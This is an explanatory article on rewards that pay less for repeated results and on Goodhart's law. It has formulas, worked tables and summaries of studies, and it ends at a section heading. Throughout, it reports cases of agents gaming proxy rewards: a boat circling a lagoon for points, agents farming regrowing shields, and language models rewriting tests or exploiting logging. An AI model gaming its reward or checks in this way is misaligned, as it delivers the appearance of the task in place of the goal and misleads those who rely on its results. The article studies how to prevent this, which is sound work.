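# Rewards that pay less for repeating past results, and their relation to Goodhart's law

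## How a reward can pay less for repetition, and what Goodhart's law says

A repetition discount is any rule that rewards an agent less for a result because the agent has achieved it before. Examples include a sales bonus that covers only the amount by which this year's sales beat the best earlier year, and a training reward that gives a game-playing program points for reaching new areas but none for retracing its steps. Designers mostly use such rules to keep an agent looking for something better. The rules also relate to Goodhart's law, a problem that economists named half a century ago and that AI researchers now encounter all the time. Rewarding a measurable stand-in for a goal tends to produce a lot of the stand-in, but sometimes very little of the goal.

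### A boat race without a finish

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to an action. After each action, the agent receives a number, the *reward*. Training changes the policy to increase the *return*, the total of the rewards over a run. If the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, training can't take it into account.

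OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

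Finishing the race was the *true objective*, what the designer wants whether or not it can be measured. The score was the *proxy*, the measurable quantity the designer rewards instead. Circling in the lagoon was an *exploit*, behaviour that scores high on the proxy but achieves little or nothing of the true objective. More training would not have fixed this, because circling scored higher than any normal completion of the course could. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) put part of the blame on the game's layout in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is a sensible way to encourage following the path, but if the items reappear, the player can keep earning rewards by staying in roughly the same place.

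In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, the agent learns from a reward function, but testers judge it by a performance function that it never observes. One environment is a boat race on a 5×5 grid, and *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives its point values. The agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Stepping off a tile and back onto it from the correct side takes two moves, so each repetition nets 1 point. Over 200 moves, the cap in that work, repeating this would earn about 100 points, while the hidden score, which measures net progress around the track, would stay at zero. An agent trained only on the visible reward learns to do this on its own. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same race on agents built from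 language models.

One more standard term needs separating from everything that follows. Most agents do not add up their rewards at face value but weight them by delay. In the notation of Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the return of a run is

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t),$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, the *time discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its face value. The effect can be drastic over long runs. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, offered a bonus for completing a level and warned in a footnote that agents might be unable to make use of it for this reason. At the $\gamma$ of 0.99 that they gave one of their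 agents, a reward 1,000 steps off keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its value.

This weighting does not discourage circling the lagoon. The weight depends only on how far ahead a reward lies, counted from the current step, so the next three targets are worth as much on the thousandth circuit as on the first.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a joke about money. In the late 1960s the Bank of England asked Charles Goodhart, then a young economist there, to find out how predictable the British public's demand for money was. As Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997), the results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used them as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, since it could use interest rates instead if the demand for money responded reliably to them. The new system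 began in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the estimated relationship broke down within a couple of years of its publication.

Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime itself, though critics blamed lax policy. Banks now competed for deposits by offering higher and higher rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such lending increases the measure of money without matching growth in the economy. Narrow money continued to behave as before. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

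Goodhart turned that observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the standard wording, that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The shorter version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry in Goodhart's own voice, credits her with it and describes the original as an offhand remark based on only limited observation.

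So the law has a pattern but no mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supply four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in the proxy, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
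- In *causal* Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing the grades.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown, as in the story of the people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The forms of Goodhart's law differ considerably in how much harm they do. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional case as $M=G+\text{noise}$, where $G$ is the goal and $M$ the proxy. A very high $M$ then usually means both a high $G$ and large positive noise. Selecting for a high $M$ therefore gives a lower $G$ than the proxy suggested, but still a higher $G$ than no selection would. In the cobra story, by contrast, the bounty left more cobras than there were before.

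CoastRunners seems closest to the cobra example. The designer rewards a metric, and the agent raises it through a cause the designer had treated as fixed, the supply of targets, which renews itself. It is harder to say whether CoastRunners is also "Goodharting" as Karwowski and colleagues use the term. They reserve it for runs in which pursuing the proxy at first improves the true objective and only later damages it, and OpenAI reports the agent's behavior at the end of training but not how well it raced earlier.

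Usage also varies for the adversarial case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned scoring model, applies the word "adversarial" only to a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and judges the models of the time too weak to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, puts such manipulation in its own category, which includes rewriting software tests and exploiting logging systems.

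### Five rules that pay less for repetition

All five rules below need an *achievement history*, a stored record of past results. Here $r_t$ is the result at attempt $t$, as the proxy measures it, $r_0$ is the starting value, and $p_t$ is the reward the agent receives. The plain reward is $p_t=r_t$.

A *count discount* shrinks the pay for a behaviour with the number of times the agent has done it:

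$$p_t=\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{n_t}},$$

where $n_t$ is that number, the present occasion included. The square root is a convenient choice for illustration, and any other falling function of $n_t$ would make a count discount as well. At the extreme the second occasion pays nothing. *Effective reinforcement learning based local search for the maximum k-plex problem* (2019), which uses learning to guide a search for dense clusters in networks, stores every solution it finds and gives a reward of 0 for one that is already on file. A milder relative leaves the main reward alone and adds a *novelty bonus*, extra reward for what is new or rare. In *New Adaptive Mechanism for Large Neighborhood Search using Dual Actor-Critic* (2026) the program chooses among several methods of repairing a partial solution, and each choice carries a bonus of $\delta(1-f/f_{\max})$, where $f$ is how often the program has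 used that method, $f_{\max}$ is the figure for the most used one, and $\delta$ sets the size of the bonus. The favourite method gets no bonus at all.

A *moving baseline* pays the difference between the current result and a running average of the earlier ones:

$$p_t=r_t-b_{t-1},\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha\,(r_t-b_{t-1}).$$

Here $b$ is the baseline and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the averaging rate. A high $\alpha$ makes the baseline catch up quickly. Results below the baseline earn the agent a negative reward. Every good result also raises the standard for the next, so the agent may hold back effort to keep the standard low, which economists call the ratchet effect.

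*Best-so-far pay* rewards only the amount by which a result exceeds the best earlier one:

$$p_t=\max\!\big(r_t-\max(r_0,\dots,r_{t-1}),\,0\big).$$

Barrett, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule to the Max-Cut problem, where the task is to divide a network into two parts so that the links cut have the greatest total value. Their agent moves one node at a time between the two parts and receives a reward when the cut beats the best so far in the run. Moves that make the cut worse carry no penalty, because the researchers want the agent to keep exploring after it finds a good solution. They also use a time discount of 0.95, so the agent's rewards are discounted for both delay and repetition.

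*Signed progress* pays for the change since the last result and charges the agent for declines:

$$p_t=r_t-r_{t-1}.$$

By default, the Sonic benchmark rewards moving right and penalizes moving left, in proportion to distance. In one stretch of the Labyrinth Zone, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds going back and regaining lost ground before making any new progress, and the rule penalizes every step of the retreat. Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their own agents only for passing their furthest horizontal position so far. They report a sizable boost in performance but give no separate figure for it. The result also concerns learning to play a game in which the proxy, horizontal progress, is close to the goal, since each level ends at a set horizontal distance.

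*Clipped progress* drops the charge for declines but keeps the last result, and not the best one, as its reference point:

$$p_t=\max(r_t-r_{t-1},\,0).$$

A combat benchmark based on the game StarCraft II shows how the difference between clipped progress and a best-so-far reward can matter. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which some units can regrow. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to delay the kill, wait for the shields to recover and then shoot them down again. The reward was in effect clipped progress, since it credited each fall in the enemy's strength and deducted nothing when that strength recovered. Signed progress would have taken the gain back during each recovery. A best-so-far reward would have given nothing for knocking a shield down to a level it had already reached.

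In an invented example that compares the rules, an agent starts from 0 and gets results of 4, 6, 5, 6 and 9. The moving baseline starts at 0 with an averaging rate of 0.5, and the count discount treats equal results as the same behaviour.

| Attempt | Plain pay | Signed progress | Clipped progress | Best-so-far pay | Moving baseline | Count discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4/√1 = 4 |
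| 2 | 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6/√1 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 0 | 0 (best is 6) | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5/√1 = 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 | 0 (best is 6) | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 6/√2 ≈ 4.24 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 3 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 9 − 5.25 = 3.75 | 9/√1 = 9 |
| Total | 30 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14.25 | ≈ 28.2 |

Signed progress and the best-so-far reward both total 9 only because the last result is also the best. Under signed progress, the intermediate steps cancel and the total is always the last result minus the starting value, so a sixth result of 3 would lower it to 3. The best-so-far total would stay at 9. Clipped progress gives an extra point because of the dip at the third attempt. As in the StarCraft trick, the agent was not penalized for losing a point but was rewarded for regaining it.

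The count discount has little effect here because only one result in the list repeats an earlier one. It has more effect when the agent settles on one result. If the sixth result were another 9, the plain reward would be 9, the count discount would give about 6.36, the moving baseline would give 1.875, and the other three rules would give nothing.

The fourth attempt also shows how the count discount differs from a time discount. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no repetition discount, the fourth reward, seen from the first attempt, shrinks from 6 to about 4.37, which is close to the count discount's 4.24 only by coincidence. If the fourth result were 7, a value the agent has not reached before, the count discount would disappear, but the time discount would still reduce the reward by 27 percent.

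The formulas leave open some choices that matter as much as the formulas themselves, including what to treat as the result. A CoastRunners score is a running total, so every target the boat hits sets a new record. A best-so-far reward based on that total would therefore give full points for every circuit of the lagoon, as a plain reward does. The designer would have to apply the rule to something else, such as distance along the course or how many times the boat has hit each target.

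The effect also depends on how long the record of past results lasts. Barrett and colleagues and Nichol and colleagues both keep it for one run. A Sonic agent that covers the first half of a level receives the full reward again on its next life. The rule therefore discourages repetition within a run, but doesn't reduce the reward for repeating the same performance across training.

Under a plain reward, the same position always earns the same amount, but under a best-so-far reward it may earn a lot or nothing, depending on what came earlier. An agent that sees only the present position cannot tell which. Barrett and colleagues therefore showed the agent how far the current cut was from the best one so far. When they removed that information for comparison, they had to go back to rewarding signed progress, and performance fell below that of the older method they were trying to beat. Because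 both the agent's information and its reward changed, the comparison cannot show how much either one contributed.

### The gap between proxy and goal

Wang and colleagues write the distance between the two as a *proxy gap*,

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^{*}(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the situation, $y$ the agent's output, $r^{*}$ the true objective and $\tilde r$ the proxy reward. A repetition discount changes $\tilde r$, so in the most literal sense it changes the gap every time it cuts a payment. That cannot be the interesting sense. Halving every reward in CoastRunners would alter all the numbers and leave the boat in the lagoon. What counts is the ordering, and Wang and colleagues accordingly define a misspecified reward as one that fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. A repetition discount, unlike a uniform cut, falls on some behaviour and spares the rest, so it can change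 which policy comes out on top.

It is an open question whether rewarding repetition less narrows the gap between proxy and goal, leaves it unchanged, or widens it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, economics, evolutionary computation and AI alignment have all addressed this question, though they seldom engage with one another's work. One view is that the gap narrows, because an agent that can no longer earn reward from its old results has to produce new ones, and some of those turn out to be what the designer wanted. A more modest view is that the discount limits losses, because the exploit still works but earns less each time, and at some point the intended goal, such as finishing a race, earns more. The opposing view, supported by formal results on proxy failure, is that the reward still measures the wrong thing, so an agent that has used up one exploit has every reason to look for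 another.

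## The view that paying less for repetition produces useful new behaviour

An agent that gets full reward for a result it can already produce has little reason to try anything else. Suppose one behaviour reliably earns 5, and the agent expects only 1 from an untried alternative that would in fact earn 8. Under a plain reward, the agent repeats the first behaviour indefinitely unless it tries the alternative by chance. Under the count discount $5/\sqrt{n}$, the familiar behaviour earns less than 1 from the 26th occasion, so the agent tries the alternative and discovers that it earns 8. A best-so-far reward works faster because the second 5 earns nothing, so even a slim chance of exceeding 5 is worth more than repeating it.

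Designers often deal with this problem by adding randomness, for instance by making the agent take a random action one time in ten. That helps with short detours, but it rarely produces the long, coordinated sequence of steps that a hard problem requires. Rewarding new results could produce such sequences more often.

### When the objective misleads the search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the idea to its extreme by removing the objective from the reward. In their field, evolutionary computation, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from those with the highest *fitness*, usually a measure of closeness to the goal. They argue that fitness often fails to reward the *stepping stones*, the intermediate results that lead to the goal. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but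 achieves nothing, and the way out begins with pushing them together. They call such problems *deceptive* and expect more deception as goals become more ambitious.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, scores a candidate $x$ by how far its behaviour lies from behaviour the search has already produced:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones that were highly novel when they appeared. The archive is an achievement history. A repeat scores near zero, and closeness to the goal does not raise the score. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only to determine when to stop.

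Lehman and Stanley argue that rewarding new behaviour can produce useful behaviour, even though there are endless ways to be different. They say that many programs do the same thing, so there are far fewer behaviours than programs, and that the simple behaviours run out. A two-legged robot learning to walk begins by falling over. It earns a reward for falling in a new way, but after a few kinds of fall the only new thing left to do is stay upright for a while.

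Their main test used a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six distance sensors and a crude compass pointing to the goal, and evolution shaped the small neural network that steered it. One version of the test rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, another rewarded them for ending far from where other robots had ended, and a control version scored them at random. The versions were otherwise identical. Each had 40 attempts at each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per attempt.

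In the easier maze, rewarding closeness to the goal and rewarding novelty both led to a solution every time, but novelty took 18,274 robots on average and closeness took 56,334. In the harder maze, dead ends led close to the goal, and the real route first led away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 attempts, compared with 4 for random scores and 3 for rewarding closeness.

Closeness to the goal was a proxy here, and a robot that parked in a dead end beside the goal exploited it by scoring high without arriving. The hard maze is therefore a real case in which rewarding novelty worked where a proxy had failed, and it is probably the best single piece of evidence for this view. But discounting repetition explains only part of the success. Lehman and Stanley also tried defining novelty by the closeness score itself, so that a robot earned more for an unusual score than for a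 common one. This variant, which is very similar to a repetition discount on the proxy, solved the maze in 11 out of 40 attempts. The rest of the improvement came from describing behaviour by where the robot ended up, which the researchers chose because they knew location was what mattered.

They also had a reliable test for success. They point out that the search could continue long after a robot had reached the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Without the test, nothing would distinguish the successful robot from the others in the archive.

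Novelty search's success also depended on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could wander into open space and always end somewhere new. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 attempts out of 100, against 2 for rewarding closeness to the goal. On the walking task, they ran each method 50 times. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres in 15 seconds on average, against 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is the "better" method in general.

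### Paying for what the agent does not yet know

Novelty search rewards new behaviour indefinitely, while a count-based bonus fades as the agent learns. Statistics can be used to estimate how fast the bonus should fade.

In a *bandit problem*, an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts. If a machine's payouts have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $n$ pulls typically misses the true mean by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma=1$, that is 0.5 after 4 pulls and 0.1 after 100. A bonus of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ therefore rewards the agent for trying each machine in proportion to the typical error in that machine's estimated mean.

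The standard algorithm of this kind, Upper Confidence Bound or UCB, serves as a benchmark for Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*. At step $t$ it picks the option $k$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(k)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_t(k)}},$$

where $Q_t(k)$ is the average payout so far and $N_t(k)$ is the number of times the agent has picked that option. The size of the bonus comes from a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. For payouts between 0 and 1, the probability that the true mean exceeds the average of $n$ pulls by more than $u$ is at most $e^{-2nu^2}$. Putting the bonus in place of $u$ makes this $t^{-4}$, which soon becomes tiny. The agent is thus ranking options by the highest value each could plausibly have. If the top option turns out well, the agent gains. If it turns out badly, the agent has at least removed a large uncertainty.

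At step 1,000, an option with 10 pulls gets a bonus of about 1.18 and one with 900 pulls gets about 0.12. The bonus has to fade because the agent learns almost nothing from another pull of a well-known option, and a large permanent bonus would keep drawing it away from the best one. The $\log t$ term grows slowly, so the agent eventually tries a neglected option again. This approach assumes that sampling reduces uncertainty, which is false for a source of noise that looks new every time.

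The count discount $r/\sqrt{n}$ uses the same square root, but it shrinks the main reward and continues to do so when there is nothing left to learn. In the example of the 5 and the 8, it leads the agent to the 8 and then shrinks that reward as well. A fading bonus leaves the main reward unchanged, which is better for learning but gives no lasting protection against a bad proxy. Once the bonus has gone, a CoastRunners agent would again receive the full reward for circling the lagoon.

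The benefit is clear when the measure is sound. Dubey and colleagues had agents choose among ten options 5,000 times. The best option gave an average reward of 1, so always choosing it would yield about 5,000. UCB collected 4,876, while an agent that followed the plain reward and chose at random a tenth of the time collected 4,384.

### Rewards measured against expectations

UCB was only a yardstick for Dubey and colleagues, who wanted to know why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. They asked whether both habits might help a learner, and built agents with the reward

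$$f=w_1\,r+w_2\,(r-Q)+w_3\,(r-\rho).$$

The first term is the plain reward. The second, called Expect, subtracts $Q$, the agent's current estimate of the action's value. This resembles a moving baseline, since $Q$ rises with good results. The third, Compare, subtracts an aspiration level $\rho$ that the designer fixes in advance. Compare is not a repetition discount, because it gives the same reward for a success however often it is repeated.

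The agents lived in small grid mazes with one food square worth 1, a few poison squares worth −1, and some traps that were hard to leave. The researchers tried 1,330 combinations of weights, along with many aspiration levels and learning settings, and reported the best agent of each type. They judged every agent by the plain reward it collected, averaged over 100 mazes.

| Maze | Plain reward only | Expect only | Compare only | Expect and Compare |
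|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7, agent may stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| 7×7, agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7×7, food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Most of the improvement came from Compare. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every visit to an empty square counts as −0.9, so the agent's estimates for familiar squares turn negative while unvisited squares keep their starting value of zero. The agent therefore goes to squares it has not visited. Expect, the part that discounts repeated success, added almost nothing when the food stayed in place. The difference between 1,447 and 1,322 is small relative to standard deviations of around 600.

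Expect was useful when the world changed. The agents used a time discount of 0.99, so under the plain reward, an agent that sits at the food learns to value the spot at $1/(1-0.99)=100$. When the food disappears, the agent takes a long time to unlearn this value. With Compare alone and an aspiration level of 0.95, the value settles at 5, and adding Expect lowers it to 1.04. With this lower value, the agent leaves the empty spot much sooner to look for the food's new location.

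Relative rewards also did harm, mostly through a badly set aspiration level. In a larger, 13×13 maze, the best Compare agent collected 103, while the agent with both terms collected 130. A simplified version, which sent the agent back to the start after each meal, showed why. Repeated visits had made the estimated values of the start squares so negative that the agent began to avoid the food, because eating meant going back there. It took three steps to reach the food from the square next to it, instead of one. Expect prevented this by keeping the estimates from sinking too far.

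In the bandit problems, comparison gave no benefit when all ten options were nearly equal. When payouts drifted constantly, an agent with the plain reward earned 32,220, one with a fixed aspiration level earned 30,880, and one whose aspiration level rose at every step earned 34,609. But in the simplified maze, the best schedule lowered the aspiration level halfway through. The researchers found these settings by checking which ones led the agent to collect the most plain reward. A designer who could check only a faulty proxy would have tuned the agent to that proxy.

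Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives a theoretical argument for rewarding surprise. The setting is an agent that chooses its own goals, and the question is how to stop it from choosing the same easy goal for ever. Gershman's answer is to have it choose by *expected prediction error*, the amount by which it expects results to exceed its own forecasts. If $\hat V(s)$ is the forecast of future reward from state $s$, the error at each step is

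$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

When the agent adds up these errors with the time discount $\gamma$, each forecast after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. What remains is

$$U(s)=V(s)-\hat V(s),$$

the true value of pursuing the goal minus the forecast. A goal that the agent has mastered has an accurate forecast, so it is worth zero, however valuable it is in itself. Someone who has just solved a maze doesn't stand at the exit reliving the victory. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, make a similar point about a reader who finishes a good book and goes back to the shop for a different one.

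While the agent pursues one goal, $\hat V$ is a fixed number, and subtracting a fixed number does not change which course of action is best. As Gershman notes, maximising expected prediction error then amounts to maximising ordinary value. So the rule makes the agent change goals, but does not change how it pursues each one. If a goal is a bad proxy, the agent will exploit it as efficiently as it would without the rule before switching to another goal.

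### Agents that must beat their own record

Engineers have had good results with simpler versions of the idea. A game-playing program that trains against itself always has an opponent about as good as it is. In *Ranked Reward*, Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018) wanted to give a program working alone the same advantage. Their task was to pack a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. They stored the program's last 250 scores and set a threshold at a chosen percentile, such as the 75th. A score above the threshold earned +1 and one below it earned −1, with ties settled at random. The threshold rose as the program improved, so a score that had once earned +1 could later earn −1.

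The benefit depended on the difficulty of the task. In three dimensions with 10 boxes, a threshold at the 50th percentile raised the trained network's score from 0.807 under the plain reward to 0.902, where 1 is a perfect packing. With 50 boxes, it raised the score from 0.762 to 0.838. In two dimensions, the same threshold raised the score from 0.938 to 0.953 with 10 boxes but brought no improvement with 50. A threshold at the 75th percentile produced the best results in training on 10 boxes, but did worse than the plain reward at every size in the two-dimensional tests. A threshold at the 90th percentile slowed learning, perhaps because the program won too rarely to learn what worked.

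Laterre and colleagues also made an exception for perfect scores, which always earned +1 however often the program had achieved them. They could recognise a perfect score because they had made each set of boxes by cutting up a single square or cube. Without the exception, a program that packed everything perfectly would have tied with its own threshold and received a random reward.

*APEX* (Wang, Leng and colleagues, 2026) used best-so-far progress to teach a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 metres high, about 114 percent of its leg length. At each moment the robot received 0 if it had exceeded its best progress in that attempt and −1 if it had not. The size of the improvement did not affect the reward, so the robot gained nothing by lunging and could move slowly enough to keep the forces on its body low. It succeeded in 98.8 percent of trials in simulation and in 44 of 45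 trials on the real robot.

The team compared this reward with six others. With two of them, which rewarded movement towards the goal or a reduction in the distance to it, the robot kept stepping back abruptly from the edge of the platform and creeping forward again. It presumably lost too little reward by retreating, as in the StarCraft shield trick, and the best-so-far reward prevented the behaviour. This is direct evidence that reducing the reward for repetition can prevent one kind of exploit, in which the agent repeats progress it has already made. However, the progress measure was sound, because it tracked the positions of the robot's body that defined a successful climb.

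Language models can also get stuck, producing the same mistake in slightly different words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, trained models on mathematics problems and kept a record of each problem's wrong answers. They sorted the errors into clusters by the model's internal activity as it began to write its final answer, a rough indicator of the reasoning behind it. A new error in a cluster $C$ then lost

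$$\min\big(\alpha\log(|C|+1),\,\beta\big)$$

from its reward, where $|C|$ is the size of the cluster. With the settings for two of their three models, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the penalty reaches its cap once a cluster holds seven errors.

Compared with DAPO, the training method Liu and colleagues built on, their method raised the share of single answers that were correct over five sets of test problems from 46.6 to 52.5 percent for the smallest model, from 55.6 to 56.5 percent for the second and from 63.1 to 66.7 percent for the third. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 128 tries rose by 1.2 to 4.4 points. Sorting the errors seems to matter, because when they put all errors into one cluster for the second model, so that any mistake counted as a repeat of any other, it scored 55.1 percent, slightly below DAPO.

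The penalty falls only on answers that the automatic checker marks as wrong. If the checker accepts a bad answer, that answer never enters the record of errors, and the model can repeat it for full reward. The other experiments also depended on a measure their designers could trust (food collected, the size of a container or arrival at the end of a maze). They are good evidence that reducing the reward for old results can help an agent do better on such a measure. None of them used a faulty measure to the end and then checked how the agent did on the real goal.

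## The view that it limits what an exploit can earn

A more cautious argument for rewarding repetition less is that it limits how much an agent can earn from an exploit, even if the agent never finds anything useful. Its supporters accept that the proxy is faulty and that the agent will find an exploit. If repeats earned the full reward, the agent's earnings from the exploit would depend only on how much time it had.

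How much an exploit can earn under a repetition discount depends on the exact rule. For example, in an invented version of the boat race, a run is long enough either for 100 circuits of the lagoon, at 30 points each, or for finishing the race, which earns 200 points once.

| Rule, applied to the points from each circuit | 100 circuits | Finishing the race |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 3,000 | 200 |
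| Count discount, $r/\sqrt{n}$ | ≈ 558 | 200 |
| Count discount, $r/n^2$ | ≈ 49 | 200 |
| Best-so-far pay | 30 | 200 |

The square-root discount removes more than 80 percent of the exploit's earnings, but circling still earns more than finishing, and the total keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of circuits. The steeper discount and the best-so-far rule cap the total. A cap helps only if the intended goal earns more than the capped total. If finishing were worth 20 points, circling in the lagoon would earn the boat more under every rule in the table.

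A discount can also give an agent less reason to push a proxy to extremes. Under a plain reward, the thousandth unit of the proxy is worth as much as the first, so the agent keeps increasing the proxy, perhaps into a range where it no longer tracks the goal. If each further unit is worth less, the agent has a reason to stop earlier and do something else.

### Rewards that work like hunger

Food is very rewarding to a hungry animal, slightly rewarding to a fed one, and unpleasant to one that has overeaten. This is an example of *homeostasis*, regulation that keeps a quantity near a healthy level. Millidge (2022), in *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards*, argues that homeostasis is evolution's solution to a small version of the alignment problem. Eating is a good proxy for health until food becomes plentiful. An animal with a fixed reward for eating would then eat until it died. Evolution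 instead produced a feedback loop in which getting food lowers the reward for getting more.

Millidge proposes building the same loop around an AI's reward, so that "the better it does, the less utility or reward it gets" from continuing. An agent with several goals would then switch to another before pushing any of them to an extreme. Millidge sees a similar pattern in the *hedonic treadmill*, people's tendency to get used to good fortune, and thinks it explains much of why humans are relatively safe. People pursue rewards all their lives, yet few pursue a single one without limit, so it must be possible to regulate reward-driven behaviour.

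Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had already given the idea a mathematical form. They describe the state of an animal's body by a list of quantities $h_i$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a target $h_i^*$. The animal's *drive* is its distance from those targets,

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

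and the reward for an outcome that changes the body's state by $K$ is the resulting fall in drive,

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K).$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ determine how heavily large deviations count. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, for example, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall. An animal that is 10 units short of food and eats meals of 2 units then gets rewards of 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4. A sixth meal takes it past the target and gives a reward of $-4$.

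A homeostatic reward closely resembles a repetition discount, but it depends on the animal's current need, not on a record of past meals. When the animal gets hungry again, the full reward comes back. A best-so-far reward never comes back, so an agent that has set a record can earn more only by beating it. A homeostatic agent has nothing to gain by acting while all its needs are met.

That difference may affect how often an agent looks for exploits. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on what to offer AI systems that want rewards, compares them to dogs. A hungry dog works harder for a trainer who is watching, but is less inclined to help when the trainer can't see it or when it has found spilled food. By that analogy, a best-so-far reward keeps an agent unsatisfied, like the hungry dog.

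Keramati and Gutkin also modelled what happens when the reward is wrong. Very tasty food, they suggest, carries a bonus $T$ that has nothing to do with need:

$$r=D(H)-D(H+K)+T.$$

In the example above, a bonus of 10 makes the sixth meal worth 6 and the seventh worth −2, so the animal overeats by one meal and stops. The researchers' simulated animals began 50 units below the target. With ordinary food they settled at the target, and with tasty food of the same nutritional value they settled above it. The error made them stop later, but they still stopped because the penalty for overeating grows with each meal while the bonus stays the same. This is probably the most persuasive example for the protective view.

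The protection also disappears when an agent wrongly expects something to meet its need. An animal has to judge food by taste and smell before digesting it, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. If a food tastes nourishing but isn't, the need remains, and by their formula the next mouthful is as rewarding as the last. The reward fades only if the animal learns that the taste is misleading. An agent that can interfere with the loop itself is also a problem, and *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports that a standard learner still gamed a homeostatic reward whose total had a provable cap.

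Millidge acknowledges several limits. Evolution's settings can fail when food becomes richer and more plentiful, as obesity shows, although nobody seems to drink too much water in the same way. An AI's designer would have to choose settings that take effect before the agent does serious harm, and would need some way to tell when it has gone too far. The second requirement brings back much of the original difficulty, because a designer who could reliably recognise harmful extremes would already know a good deal about the true objective.

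Changing preferences also make an agent exploitable. A trader could buy food cheaply from an agent that has just eaten and sell it back at a higher price when the agent is hungry. Millidge considers this tolerable because hunger takes time to return, which limits how fast the agent can lose money.

### Several limited goals at once

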